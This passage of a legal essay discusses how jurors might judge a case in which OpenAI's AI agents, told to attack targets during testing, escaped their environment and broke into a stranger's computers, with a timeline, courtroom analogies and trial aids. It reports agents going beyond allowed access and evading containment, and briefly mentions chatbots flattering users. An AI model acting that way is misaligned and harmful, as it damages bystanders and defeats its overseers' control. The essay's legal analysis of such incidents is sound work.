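| Late May | "Its own people saw the agents get out." | "One team saw agents online. Going online isn't breaking in." |
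| 27 June | "An alarm went off. Staff found the cause and let it run." | "Staff looked into the alarm and traced it to activity inside our own network." |
| 5 July | "It learned that the agents had taken over a company system only after the system crashed." | "We shut that system down and cut off the agents' access." |
| 7 July | "Two days later it started again, with nobody watching." | "We started again after repairing the flaw." |
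| 11 July | "They broke into a stranger's computers, and it took the company nine days to realise." | "They found a way out that we hadn't foreseen. We told the victim the day we found out." |

The victim's account leaves out the repair, and OpenAI's leaves out the missing alarm. Jurors would have to decide whether the repair dealt with the danger that staff saw or should have seen, a question that is easier to understand than the software.

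The victim's lawyer might also compare the agents to a dog that has already bitten someone. The comparison shows why an earlier escape matters, but it could lead jurors to think that OpenAI must pay no matter how careful it was, as the owner of such a dog sometimes must. It also leaves out that OpenAI had told its agents to attack something, so a guard dog that gets out during training would be a closer comparison.

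Either side might prefer to compare the case to a sample escaping from a laboratory. OpenAI's lawyer would emphasise that scientists study dangerous things to protect the public, and the victim's lawyer that safety depends entirely on containment. The comparison suits a containment failure well. But a virus can keep spreading after the laboratory closes, while OpenAI could stop its agents by ending the runs on its own machines. The comparison may therefore make the danger seem more frightening and the company more helpless than they were.

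The law professor Paul Ohm compares the agents to employees. This comparison helps the victim most, because jurors know that a firm is usually responsible for what its employees do. In a criminal trial, it could seriously mislead jurors by suggesting the human intent that the prosecution lacks. OpenAI could try to use the comparison in its own defense by calling the agents rogue employees, but that comes close to blaming the AI, which section 1714.46 forbids in civil cases.

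### Are jurors fit to decide technical fault?

The case against juries is strongest where the decision depends on small probabilities. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* reports that mock jurors made especially large errors about unlikely accidents with very large losses, and that state judges made fewer mistakes. An AI test with a tiny chance of disabling a hospital poses that kind of risk. Jurors also see only the test that went wrong, not the thousands that harmed nobody. And because juries don't give reasons, their verdicts offer other developers little guidance.

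Jurors could decide much of a case against a developer without technical knowledge. They would need expert help to understand how an agent left its test environment, but not to judge whether a company that had seen agents escape should have assigned someone to monitor them. Reasonable care is a standard for how people should treat one another, and engineers have no special authority to decide how much danger strangers should accept. Juries also agree with judges more often than their critics might expect. In *The American Jury* (1966), Kalven and Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided more than 3,500 criminal trials, and the judges agreed with the jury in about 78 percent of them.

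Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, an essay on the Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI, argues more broadly for letting courts deal with AI. It points out that major AI laws in Europe and America did not mention the danger of chatbots flattering their users, which is central to that case. Lawsuits start from past harm, so they can reveal dangers that legislators overlooked. The essay also warns that unchecked litigation could crush the American AI industry, and calls for legislation to guide judges and for technical standards of care. Such standards would also give jurors something firmer to rely on than rival experts' opinions.

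The evidence so far suggests that jurors can judge a decision to restart a system after a known escape, if someone explains the events clearly. They are less suited to deciding whether a test was useful enough to justify a 0.1 percent chance of disaster. Judges would probably do somewhat better at that, but they are prone to hindsight bias too.

### What would help them?

Judges can appoint a neutral expert so that jurors don't have to choose between experts hired by each side. In 1996, a federal judge appointed four scientists to review claims that silicone breast implants caused disease throughout the body. After about two years, they found no good evidence for those claims. A similar panel could explain how AI agents behave and what monitoring can detect. It would be harder to recruit because so many specialists have worked for the developers. Jurors might also defer to the panel on whether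 the company had been careful enough, which is for the jury to decide.

An agreed glossary would be cheaper, but the lawyers would argue over the wording. "The agents escaped" suggests a deliberate breakout, while "the agents used an unintended network path" sounds like a routine technical fault. "The agents reached the internet without permission" is accurate and favours neither side.

California's court rules encourage judges to let jurors submit written questions for witnesses. Diamond and colleagues (2006) studied 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors can also submit questions, and found that they did so mainly to clarify the evidence and check what witnesses had told them. A juror might ask whether anyone could have stopped the agents on 27 June, a point both lawyers may have obscured with technical detail.

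Splitting the trial can also help. In California, a defendant can insist that jurors hear nothing about its wealth until they have found it liable and guilty of malice, oppression or fraud. That would prevent a developer's large valuation from influencing the decision on fault, but it would not reduce hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a more radical proposal, in which jurors would judge the precautions before learning what had happened. They note that no court had tried it, and that jurors would probably guess from the lawsuit that there had been an accident.
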